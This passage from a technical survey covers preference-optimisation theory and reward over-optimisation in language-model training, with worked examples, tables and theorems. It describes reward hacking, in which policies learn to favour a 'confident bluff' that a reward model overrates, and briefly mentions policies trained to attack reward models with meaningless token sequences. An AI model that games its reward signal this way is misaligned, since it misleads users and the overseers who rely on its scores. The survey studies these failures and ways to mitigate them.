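| Excellent | 0.05% | 1 | 0 | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| Faulty | 0.05% | 0 | 1 | 96% | 0.5% |
| Poor | 49.9% | 0 | 0 | under 0.01% | 0.03% |

If a policy always gives a response whose reference probability is p, its KL penalty is β ln(1/p). For the faulty answer that is 0.38, less than the 0.5 it appears to gain over the standard answer. The chi-squared penalty, β C(π), is β/p for the same policy, or 100 for the faulty answer.

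A larger β would make the KL penalty more effective here. At β = 0.15, the policy gives the standard answer 94% of the time. But β has to stay above about 1/(2 ln n), which is still 0.036 with a million comparisons. A strong penalty also limits what the policy can learn from responses that the data cover well. In a more elaborate construction in the same paper, the KL penalty fails at every β.

The chi-squared penalty works because it measures how badly errors in the reward can mislead the policy. Let s be the root-mean-square error of the fitted reward on the reference's responses, again ignoring a constant for each prompt. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average error on the new policy's responses is

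E_π|error| = E_ref[(π/π_ref) |error|] ≤ s√C(π)

The penalized objective can exceed the true reward by at most s√C(π) − β C(π), which is never more than s²/(4β), however far the policy moves.

Chi-squared preference optimisation, written χPO, builds this into DPO's loss by replacing each log ρ with ρ + log ρ, where ρ = π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x). It also clips the resulting reward gap between the two responses to the range from −2R_max to 2R_max, which is a different operation from PPO's clip on probability ratios. The best policy satisfies

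ρ + log ρ = (r(x,y) − a constant for the prompt)/β

Sakhi and colleagues' equation for squared losses on old responses has the same form when τ = 1, so a low fixed baseline acts like an added chi-squared penalty. With R_max = 1 and β = 0.05, the added penalty limits the increase in any response's probability to a factor of about 20, while a KL penalty alone allows a factor of up to several hundred million.

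For a suitable β, Huang, Zhan and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − δ the trained policy π̂ satisfies

J(π′) − J(π̂) ≲ V_max e^(2R_max) √(C(π′) log(|Π|/δ)/n)

Here |Π| is the number of policies the network could represent, V_max bounds the reward gaps those policies imply, and ≲ means "at most, up to a constant factor." The data must cover π′ but not every other policy. The best β depends on C(π′), which the trainer does not know. Setting β proportional to 1/√n avoids this dependence, but the error then grows in proportion to C(π′) instead of its square root.

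The factor e^(2R_max) is about 3,000 if rewards range from 0 to 4, and the number of comparisons needed grows with its square. It arises because binary choices carry little information about the size of a large reward gap, since people choose the better answer nearly every time whether the gap is 4 or 6. Ratings measure the gap directly, so a similar bound for regression on ratings should not need this factor, provided that the ratings are unbiased measurements of the reward with limited noise.

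Cyclic preferences, which no reward can represent, require more coverage. The goal is then a policy that no other policy beats on average, and Huang, Zhan and colleagues prove that single-policy coverage cannot guarantee finding one. Gao and colleagues' theorem for this version of REBEL assumes that μ covers every policy. Its guarantee is for an equal mixture of the policies from all rounds.

Pairwise losses can lower both responses' probabilities, which also weakens their built-in penalty on offline data. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) expands DPO's and IPO's losses around the reference policy. The penalty part is the squared difference between two log-ratios, which does not change when both responses become less likely by the same factor. In a test with four possible responses, the penalty's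 gradient nearly aligned with the KL gradient when β was large, but the two could point in opposing directions when β was small.

Nguyen and colleagues multiply each pair's loss by the two responses' probability ratios. They prove that this gives an unbiased estimate of the loss on fresh responses if both policies can produce the same responses. Because the ratios are very noisy, the researchers then limit the weights on the loss, which reintroduces some bias.

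### Coverage in long responses

The divergences measured in real training runs imply very poor coverage. By Jensen's inequality, C(π) is at least e^KL. REBEL's 2.8-billion-parameter summarisation model had a divergence of 29 from the supervised model, so its C(π) relative to that model was at least e^29, or about four trillion. An offline bound that requires a number of comparisons proportional to C(π) is not useful for a policy that far from the supervised model. These summaries had at most 53 tokens, and coverage can be much worse for longer responses. If each token multiplies C(π) by just 1.01, C(π) is about 1.7 for 53 tokens but 21,000 for 1,000.

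This problem affects REBEL's own theorem less, because the theorem's base distribution can be the current policy, which can move towards better responses. But the maximum ratio, C, can be very large even when each token's probability changes only modestly. In the earlier example of 200 tokens that each become 10% more likely, C is at least 190 million, and keeping √(10Cε) below 0.1 requires a squared error under 10⁻¹¹.

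*The Coverage Principle* (2025) measures the share of responses from the target distribution that are at least N times as likely under that distribution as under the model. A few extreme ratios cannot dominate this measure. The paper proves that a model needs good coverage, meaning a small share, for best-of-N sampling to succeed. This method generates N responses and keeps the best. For reasoning tasks, the paper proposes counting only the final answer, because a model may be very unlikely to write one particular proof and still reach the right answer 30% of the time.

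Huang, Jiang and colleagues measure coverage by how many responses a policy must generate to find an optimal one. Best-of-N samples from the base model, so the base model's coverage determines how well best-of-N works. In policy optimisation, the policy being trained generates the responses, so convergence depends on that policy's coverage. Starting from a base model that often produces good answers therefore does not guarantee convergence if training makes those answers rare.

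Poor coverage makes some extra computation unavoidable. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) considers algorithms that can access a language model only by sampling from it. For a simplified linear model, it proves that poor coverage need not increase the amount of feedback required, but does impose a minimum running time on every such algorithm. If good responses appear once in a million samples, a well-designed algorithm can avoid having people label a million responses, but it still has to generate an enormous number.

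*Bootstrapping LLMs via Preference-Based Policy Optimization* (Jia, 2026) assumes that the true reward is a linear function of d known features. Its algorithm collects one new comparison per round and chooses the policy that does best under the least favourable reward consistent with the data. Its total regret over K rounds is at most of order κd√K, ignoring logarithmic factors, and no algorithm can guarantee better than order d√K. The factor κ again comes from the Bradley–Terry model, and is about 57 if reward differences reach 4.

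Ignoring constants, an average regret of 0.1 per round requires about 100d² comparisons in the worst case, where d is the number of features. For 4,096 features, that is about 1.7 billion comparisons. Stiennon and colleagues trained a useful reward model on about 65,000, so real preferences must be much easier to learn than the worst case. Like REBEL's guarantee, Jia's sample-size result guarantees a good policy in some round, but not necessarily the last.

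### Whether a network can reach the target

DRO's theorem allows π to be any distribution, and the χPO theorem assumes that the network can represent the best policy. This is demanding for a language model because the best policy's probability for the first token depends on the average of e^(r/β) over every possible continuation, so the network must predict how much reward each beginning will lead to.

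Suppose a prompt asks for a password that produces a given cryptographic hash, and the reward is 1 for the correct password and 0 otherwise. A program can check an answer instantly, but at a small enough β the best policy, π*, writes the password straight away, which no practical network could do if the hash is secure. Most prompts are less extreme, but a difficult mathematics problem poses the same obstacle. When a network cannot represent π*, the policy that minimises a squared loss depends on how often each response appears in the data, so it is no longer true that any data source leads to the same optimum.

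Gradient descent may also fail to find a minimum that the network could represent. REBEL's theorem rules out this problem by assuming that ε is small. Gao and colleagues argue that large networks are flexible enough for this assumption to be reasonable, but in their first chat round β was so small that no realistic training could have reached the resulting targets.

### What is proved for PPO and trust regions

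PPO's clip descends from Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), a 2015 method that limits each update explicitly. As *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) explains, TRPO maximises a surrogate objective, the average over old samples of each action's probability ratio times its advantage, while keeping the new policy within a set distance of the old one. Its theorem has the form

true improvement ≥ surrogate improvement − a penalty that grows with the distance

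If the surrogate improves by more than the penalty, the average reward must rise. Exact mirror descent has a similar guarantee, but this one does not require a perfect fit.

If a whole response is treated as one action, the surrogate exactly equals the true improvement, however far the policy has moved, but the response's probability ratio is very noisy. The penalty covers the error from using the less noisy token ratios instead.

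The classical penalty is far too large for language models. TRPO's theory discounts later rewards by a factor γ per step. *Fibration Policy Optimization* (2026) shows that the region TRPO guarantees has a radius of (1 − γ)/(8γ). This radius is 0.0013 at γ = 0.99 and zero at γ = 1, the usual value for language models, so the guarantee then covers no change to the policy.

*Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives bounds for responses of finite length T without discounting, including one based on the average divergence, which is tighter for long responses. The classical bound grows with T². *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calculates that for a 4,096-token response with a maximum reward of 1, the classical bound allows an error of up to 1,677 even if the divergence is at most 0.0001 at every token.

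The masking paper proves tighter bounds and enforces them by dropping whole responses that exceed a limit. Its bounds depend on the largest divergence at any token, which PPO's token-level clip cannot control. *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that a change to an early token affects every later token, so the limits should be tighter near the start of a response and account for changes already accumulated.

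Because PPO's clip doesn't keep the policy inside a trust region, PPO does not inherit TRPO's guarantee. Döring, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *An Approximate Ascent Approach To Prove Convergence of PPO*, set the connection aside and treat each batch as one true policy gradient step followed by steps that become less accurate. They prove that the error in the gradient grows at most in proportion to how far the parameters have moved since sampling. With exact gradients, N batches, K steps per batch and a small enough learning rate η, the smallest gradient reached during training satisfies

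min |∇J|² ≤ 2Δ₀/(ηNK) + η²(K − 1)(2K − 1)R²G²/6

Δ₀ is the initial gap to the best average reward, and R and G are constants of the problem. More steps per batch reduce the first term but increase the second. Going from 4 to 16 steps makes the second term 22 times as large. This increase is consistent with the instability that Çağatan and colleagues saw when they reused batches many times, although the theorem gives no threshold for collapse.

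Döring and colleagues also cover sampled gradients, but they assume a well-behaved critic, and they clip ratios on both sides regardless of the advantage's sign. A small gradient is also a weak guarantee, because a bad policy can have one. In the earlier example with two answers, the gradient is p(1 − p)d, where p is the probability of the better answer and d is the reward difference. At p = 0.000001, the gradient is almost zero, but the policy is nearly the worst possible.

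*A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping* (Su, Liu and colleagues, 2026) covers PPO with its actual clip and a critic that learns alongside the policy. With suitable step sizes, the bounds on the gradient and on the critic's error shrink in proportion to T^(−2/5) after T updates. The analysis assumes that the policy stays within a KL budget at every update, since the clip does not ensure this. The clip adds an error term proportional to (1 + 1/ε)², where ε is the clipping range, so a narrower range makes the bound worse.

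The theorems also assume a minimum probability for every relevant action. If every token in a 128,000-token vocabulary is relevant, that minimum is at most 1/128,000. Part of the bound grows with the inverse square of the minimum, which is then at least about 16 billion. Su and colleagues state that their guarantees do not cover unrestricted neural PPO.

REBEL's theorem gives a stronger conclusion than the theorems for clipped PPO because it compares the average reward with that of any covered policy. But it assumes that each regression succeeds, while the PPO theorems analyse the gradient steps. None of these results proves that gradient descent on a real language model reaches a policy with near-optimal reward, with or without clipping.

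None of these theorems shows that the reward matches what people want. For DRO, REBEL and PPO, r is just the number used in training. If r is higher for longer answers, the theorems guarantee longer answers. The χPO theorem distinguishes the fitted reward from a true one, but it defines the true reward by labellers' choices. If labellers prefer a confident error to a cautious correct answer, the error has the higher true reward.

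| Result | Guarantee | Main assumptions | Gap for language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRO, unique minimum | The only minimum is the KL-regularised optimum | The data source and the reference can produce the same responses; π can be any distribution | A finite dataset leaves most responses unconstrained |
| DRO, wrong threshold | A limit on the error in every response's probability | Exact minimisation over the policy | The trainer can evaluate the limit only after training |
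| REBEL, regret | One of T policies is within order √(1/T) + √(Cε) of any covered policy | Small error on new pairs in every round; bounded implied advantages | C can be enormous, and the last policy may be worse |
| Exact mirror descent | The average reward never falls | No error on any possible pair | Supervised learning cannot ensure a perfect fit |
| χPO | The shortfall against a covered policy shrinks as √(C/n) | Bradley–Terry labels; a network that can represent the target; bounded implied rewards | C is at least e^KL, and the best β depends on unknown coverage |
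| Trust regions | The reward rises if the surrogate gains more than the penalty | A limit on how far the policy moves | The classical penalty grows with the square of response length |
| Clipped PPO | The gradient becomes small at some point in training | A smooth objective and an accurate or learnable critic; for Su and colleagues, also a KL budget and a minimum probability | A poor policy can have a small gradient |

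## When a higher reward stops meaning a better response

When the reward does not match what people want, training can over-optimise it, so that the measured reward keeps rising while people would see the answers stop improving or get worse. This is also called reward hacking, and it is an example of Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

### How selecting for a score selects for its errors

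A reward model's score is the true quality of a response plus an error. High-scoring responses tend to have both high quality and errors that raise their scores, so training for high scores favours both. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives a formula for the simplest case, where quality and error are independent and normally distributed. On average, quality accounts for Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error)) of the amount by which a score exceeds the average. If the two variances are equal, a response that scores 2 points above average is expected to be only 1 point better than average.

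In that case, quality still rises with the score, but more slowly. Quality falls only if the errors are concentrated in the responses that training favours. This example is adapted from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026). A reference policy gives a careful answer 49% of the time, a vague one 49% of the time and a confident bluff 2% of the time. These answers deserve 4, 3 and 1 stars, respectively. The reward model rates the first two correctly but gives the bluff 5. The table shows the exact KL-regularised optimum for several values of β.

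| β | Share of bluffs | Average predicted rating | Average true rating | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 2% | 3.53 | 3.45 | 0 |
| 2 | 4% | 3.68 | 3.52 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 8% | 3.83 | 3.53 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | 21% | 4.12 | 3.28 | 0.58 |
| 0.25 | 69% | 4.68 | 1.94 | 2.26 |

This reward model is excellent by the usual test. It correctly ranks 92% of pairs of different answers drawn from the reference policy. Its one mistake involves the bluff, and it matters little until training makes the bluff common.

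*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz et al., 2026) proves an identity that explains why a higher reward can stop meaning a better response. The gain in true quality equals the covariance, over the reference policy's responses, between true quality and the weight e^(r/β)/Z that training gives each response. When β is large, the weight rises almost linearly with the reward, so a positive correlation between reward and quality is enough for improvement. When β is small, most of the weight goes to the few responses with the highest scores, so only the accuracy of those scores matters.

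An inaccurate reward does not necessarily make responses worse, since a reward model that overrates every answer by the same amount still ranks them perfectly. Response quality can rise and then fall, but *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) also lists steady improvement, immediate decline, and decline followed by recovery as possibilities.

### The founding experiments

Measuring over-optimisation with people would take an enormous number of labels, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton instead used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project as the "gold" standard of quality. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, which they used to train smaller "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy and tracked both the gold and proxy scores. They did this with PPO without a KL penalty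 and with best-of-n sampling, in which the proxy picks the best of n responses.

The proxy score kept rising while the gold score rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the gold score followed

best-of-n: d(a − b·d)

PPO: d(a − b·log d)

where a and b are constants that depend on the reward model. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and the PPO curve at d = e^(a/b − 1). The team chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

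Larger proxy reward models and more data raised the peak. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were barely better than chance. Using four times as much data helped a lot, but repeating the same data four times did not. A larger policy gained less from training but peaked at almost the same divergence.

In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, whatever the KL penalty, so adding the penalty worked like stopping early. They warn that this result may be sensitive to their settings. They also remark that PPO's own limit on each update slows the policy's drift, and that this seemed to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit penalty. They did not know why. This is a reason not to dismiss the clip altogether, though Clipping-Free Policy Optimization later did better than the clipped loss once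 the scores were corrected for the judge's preference for long answers.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found the same hump with DPO and its relatives, even though these methods have no separate reward model to exploit. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the Reddit summaries, using DPO, IPO and SLiC (a loss that stops pushing a pair apart once βh reaches 1). They tried seven values of β for each loss, and GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

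Win rates rose and then fell as divergence grew. With weak penalties, most 6.9-billion-parameter runs performed best after a quarter of one pass through the data. IPO was less prone to the decline than DPO and SLiC, and the larger models were less prone to it than the smallest. The PPO formula fitted these win rates well, but a parabola in d fitted them about equally well.

Within each model size, the usual training statistics, loss and the accuracy with which the policy's log-ratios ranked the pairs, had no clear relationship with the win rate. The team attributes this to pairwise losses, which leave the probability of responses outside the data underconstrained. In a toy problem with one labelled pair, all three losses moved substantial probability to sequences that appeared in neither response.

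### Newer models and larger datasets

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how far a given amount of data can safely take a policy. In their theoretical model, true rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A policy that uses M comparisons and has a divergence of at most K can gain no more than

σ √(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

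where p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Beyond a divergence of about ln(pM), the data cannot support further gains. Doubling the data therefore justifies only about 0.7 more divergence.

They tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter Nemotron reward model as the gold standard and Qwen3 proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, each trained on M comparisons, with M ranging from 600 to 300,000. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score, and a curve in ln M explained 99.0%. The experiment therefore hardly distinguishes between these two curves, but it clearly rules out growth in proportion to M or √M. If the gain is proportional to √(ln M), going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by only 40%.

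The rule is hard to apply to a training run because Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted existing responses rather than training a policy. Gao and colleagues found that PPO reaches a far higher divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement. REBEL's 2.8-billion-parameter summariser reached a divergence of 29, while the logarithm of the roughly 65,000 published comparisons for that task is 11.

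Over-optimisation also appears when a grader scores answers against a rubric, a list of points that a good answer should cover. In a medical experiment in *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the training score and the gold score at first rose together. The gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and had fallen by step 600, while the training score kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak.

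### Heavy-tailed errors and the KL penalty

In all these experiments the policy had to move some distance before quality fell. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that for some reward errors no distance is safe. They write the reward as true quality plus an error, and call a distribution heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential e^(−tx). If the reference policy's rewards are heavy-tailed, then for any target reward, however high, and any divergence from the reference policy, however small, some policy reaches the target within that divergence.

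The proof constructs the policy. It takes all responses with a reward above a threshold t and raises their total probability to c/t, which raises the average reward by at least about c. The divergence is roughly

(c/t) · ln[(c/t) / P(reward > t)]

The table shows what a gain of at least about 10 requires for a heavy tail, where P(reward > t) = 1/t³, and for an exponential tail, where P(reward > t) = e^(−t).

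| Threshold t | New share of responses above t | KL, heavy tail | KL, exponential tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, the same gain requires almost no divergence from the reference. In the last row, 99,999 responses in 100,000 are what the reference would have produced. If true quality has a light tail, such a small divergence can hardly change its average, so the reward can grow without limit while quality stays at the level of the reference.

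The theorem shows that such policies exist, but it doesn't show that training finds them. In the heavy-tailed example, the reference model produces a response with a reward above 1,000 once in a billion samples, so on-policy training would never sample one unless the model generalised towards it. Kwa and colleagues think reward and divergence are more likely to grow together.

Kwa and colleagues also prove that weakening the penalty raises quality without limit if the error is light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit. But independence is a strong condition. Suppose quality is normally distributed with variance 1, and the reward model is exact for very good and very bad answers but has an unbiased error of variance 4 for ordinary ones, those within one standard deviation of the average. The highest scores then go almost entirely to ordinary answers with large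 positive errors, and selecting for ever higher scores brings average quality back to its starting level. They suspect that this kind of dependence explains the declines that Gao and colleagues measured.

The reward models they tested mostly did not meet the heavy-tail condition. Scores from a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model on random tokens, and from the 7-billion-parameter Starling model on text by a Llama chat model, looked roughly normally distributed. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. A deliberate search for high-scoring token sequences found one with a score of 2.24, against an average of 0.33. A model that produced this sequence 1% of the time would raise its average reward by only about 0.02 at a divergence of 13, a very small gain for such a large divergence.

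Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, likewise describe common open reward models as roughly light-tailed on ordinary prompts. They got heavier tails by training a policy to attack a reward model with meaningless token sequences. Under a KL penalty, the score from the attacked reward model kept rising, while the score from another reward model rose and then fell. Heavy tails are therefore rare in ordinary use, but optimisation can produce them.

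### What graded feedback changes

A larger recorded reward gap between two answers pushes the model harder, whether the gap comes from quality or from error. With REBEL's squared loss, an error in the reward difference shifts the target for the log-ratio gap, and the shift grows as β shrinks. Wrong binary labels all start with the same push, but they can still do harm because DPO can keep widening the log-ratio gap for a single wrong label.

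Zhang, Li and colleagues came close to testing the effect of reward magnitude directly. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with GRPO, raising the absolute value of each reward to a power κ and keeping its sign. This preserves every ranking but stretches the gaps. At κ = 8, scores of 1.5 and 3 become about 26 and 6,561. With a KL penalty, the score from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed for κ of 6, 8 and 10. Since the rankings were the same in every run, the stretched gaps must have caused the difference. It is less clear how much of the difference came from the shape of the rewards and how much from their scale relative to β. These powers also stretch the gaps more than any labeller's use of a five-star scale would.

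The collapse disappeared when the KL divergence was replaced with a Rényi divergence of order 2 or more, which penalizes large probability ratios much more heavily. The Rényi divergence of order 2 is the logarithm of the coverage coefficient C(π) that underlies the chi-squared penalty. At the same β, these Rényi penalties are never weaker than a KL penalty, so part of the benefit may come from a stricter limit.

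Another option is to cap the reward. Star ratings are already capped, which rules out the catastrophic heavy-tailed case, but the bluff example used a five-star scale and still went wrong. Replacing ratings with ranks compresses the top of the scale further. In that example, the bluff's rank is 1, the careful answer's is 0.98 and the vague answer's is 0.49, so the bluff leads the careful answer by only 0.02. A model trained on these ranks with β = 0.1 gives the careful answer 95% of the time and the bluff 5%, for an average true rating of 3.85, which is higher than in any row of the earlier table. With β = 0.001, the model still gives the bluff almost always.

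Even if the rare answer really deserved its five stars, its rank would be the same, and at β = 0.1 the policy would still give it only 5% of the time. Kwa and colleagues make a similar point about a stock-trading program, where capping the rewards removes the incentive to seek enormous gains or avoid enormous losses.

More precise labels also cannot remove the data limit in Aouad and colleagues' model. Their proof bounds the policy's gain by the quality of the best relevant response in the dataset. This bound would hold even if labellers gave the exact quality of every response, and binary comparisons already come within a constant factor of the bound. But the model assumes that one response's quality gives no information about another's. Real reward models generalise between responses, so grades might help them more.

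Nobody seems to have plotted the curves that would show whether overoptimization differs between training on grades and training on binary comparisons. That would require the same people to judge the same answers both ways, with one policy trained on each set of judgments. Gao, Rafailov and Aouad and their colleagues all trained on binary comparisons. QRPO and REBEL avoided DPO's bias towards long answers in one test, but the numerical scores came from a reward model rather than from people.

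### Remedies

Nguyen and colleagues importance-weight each pair's DPO loss, multiplying it by both responses' probability ratios. If both responses become ten times less likely, the weight falls to 0.01 and the pair almost stops affecting training. This works as automatic early stopping in the situation that pairwise losses handle worst.

Researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 on summaries labelled by a gold reward model. At β = 0.01, the performance of DPO and most of its regularised variants peaked after 30–40% of the data and then declined. Performance with the weighted loss stayed level or kept improving, and the model's divergence settled at about 30. In dialogue, GPT-4 preferred the weighted-loss model's answers over those in the dataset 74.0% of the time, compared with 71.1% for DPO. On AlpacaEval, the weighted-loss model won 6.3% of comparisons, compared with 5.8% for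 DPO and 6.9% for χPO. The method makes over-training less harmful, but a bias in the labels still affects every pair that keeps its weight.

**Ensembles.** Several reward models are less likely to overrate the same bluff than one. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that common ways of combining their scores are limits or approximations of one cautious formula:

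r̃ = −β log[average of e^(−r/β)]

The formula approaches the mean score for large β and the lowest score for small β. If the scores are normally distributed, it gives the mean minus the variance divided by 2β. Suppose eight of ten models give the bluff 5 stars and two give it 1. The mean is 4.2, which is still higher than the careful answer's 4, but at β = 1 the formula gives 2.5.

If all ten reward models give a bad response 5 stars, the formula also gives it 5. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) found such shared errors in *Helping or Herding?*. Ensembles reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it, and they worked better when their members had been pre-trained separately. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) explains that averaging cancels the errors peculiar to each judge but leaves the shared ones open to exploitation.

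The cautious formula also works only if disagreement between models reflects real uncertainty. Graded feedback is useful here because, as Hahami and colleagues point out, binary training gives a 51% preference and a 99% preference the same label, which damages calibration. They recommend keeping the labeller's degree of confidence.

A single reward model can also be fine-tuned to avoid overestimates. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), this made the KL penalty unnecessary, and policies trained without the penalty did better than those trained with it.

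**Reward distillation.** Distilled DPO trains the language model to match a reward model's score differences, which stops one noisy label from widening the gap between two responses indefinitely. It also copies the reward model's mistakes, such as five stars for a bluff, so it needs a cautious reward model. Rafailov, Nguyen and their colleagues did not test it in their over-optimisation experiments, so its effect on the curve is unknown.

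Stopping training when answer quality peaks is simple, but neither the reward nor the training loss shows when that happens. To find the peak, someone must judge answers from several saved models without using the reward model. Those judgements can also become training data for a new reward model. In the bluff example, a hundred rated answers would include about two bluffs if they came from the reference policy and about 21 if they came from the policy trained at β = 0.5. Those 21 would be enough for a new reward model to learn that bluffs deserve one star.

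Ziegler and colleagues' summaries improved when labelling continued, which fits this account. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), repeated retraining on new feedback slows over-optimisation, but each round helps less than the last. Of these remedies, only fresh ratings add information about the policy's current answers.

### Failures of the optimiser and of the feedback

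When training goes badly, plotting the reward alongside an independent human judgement helps locate the fault. If the reward collapses, as it did on Countdown, the optimiser has failed, and a clip, a smaller step or a regression target may help. The optimiser can also fail less visibly, by reaching a lower reward than it could have. Monteiro Paes and colleagues calculated the highest possible reward at each level of divergence from the reference model on a safety task and a summarisation task. Best-of-n came close to that limit, while PPO, GRPO and DPO fell well short, so better algorithms could increase the reward without moving further from the reference.

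If the reward rises while human judgement falls, the problem is in the feedback, and a better optimiser can make the responses worse. Every row of the bluff table is an exact solution, yet at β = 0.25 an algorithm that stayed far from the optimum would have given users better answers. Gao and colleagues' results are consistent with this. When they plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead of the divergence, PPO and best-of-n looked much alike, although PPO peaked somewhat higher.

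Direct losses on a fixed dataset can fail in two ways at once. The loss can shift probability to responses outside the dataset, which importance weights can reduce. The labels can also favor longer responses, but importance weights can't reduce that bias because it comes from the feedback rather than the loss.

The experiments can also miss errors in their own measure of quality, which is a large reward model or GPT-4. They show when the proxy's scores diverge from this judge's, but not when the judge is wrong. If the judge makes the same mistakes as the labellers, both sets of scores rise together. Changing the training loss can't correct those mistakes, because the labellers would need more time, better evidence or more expertise.
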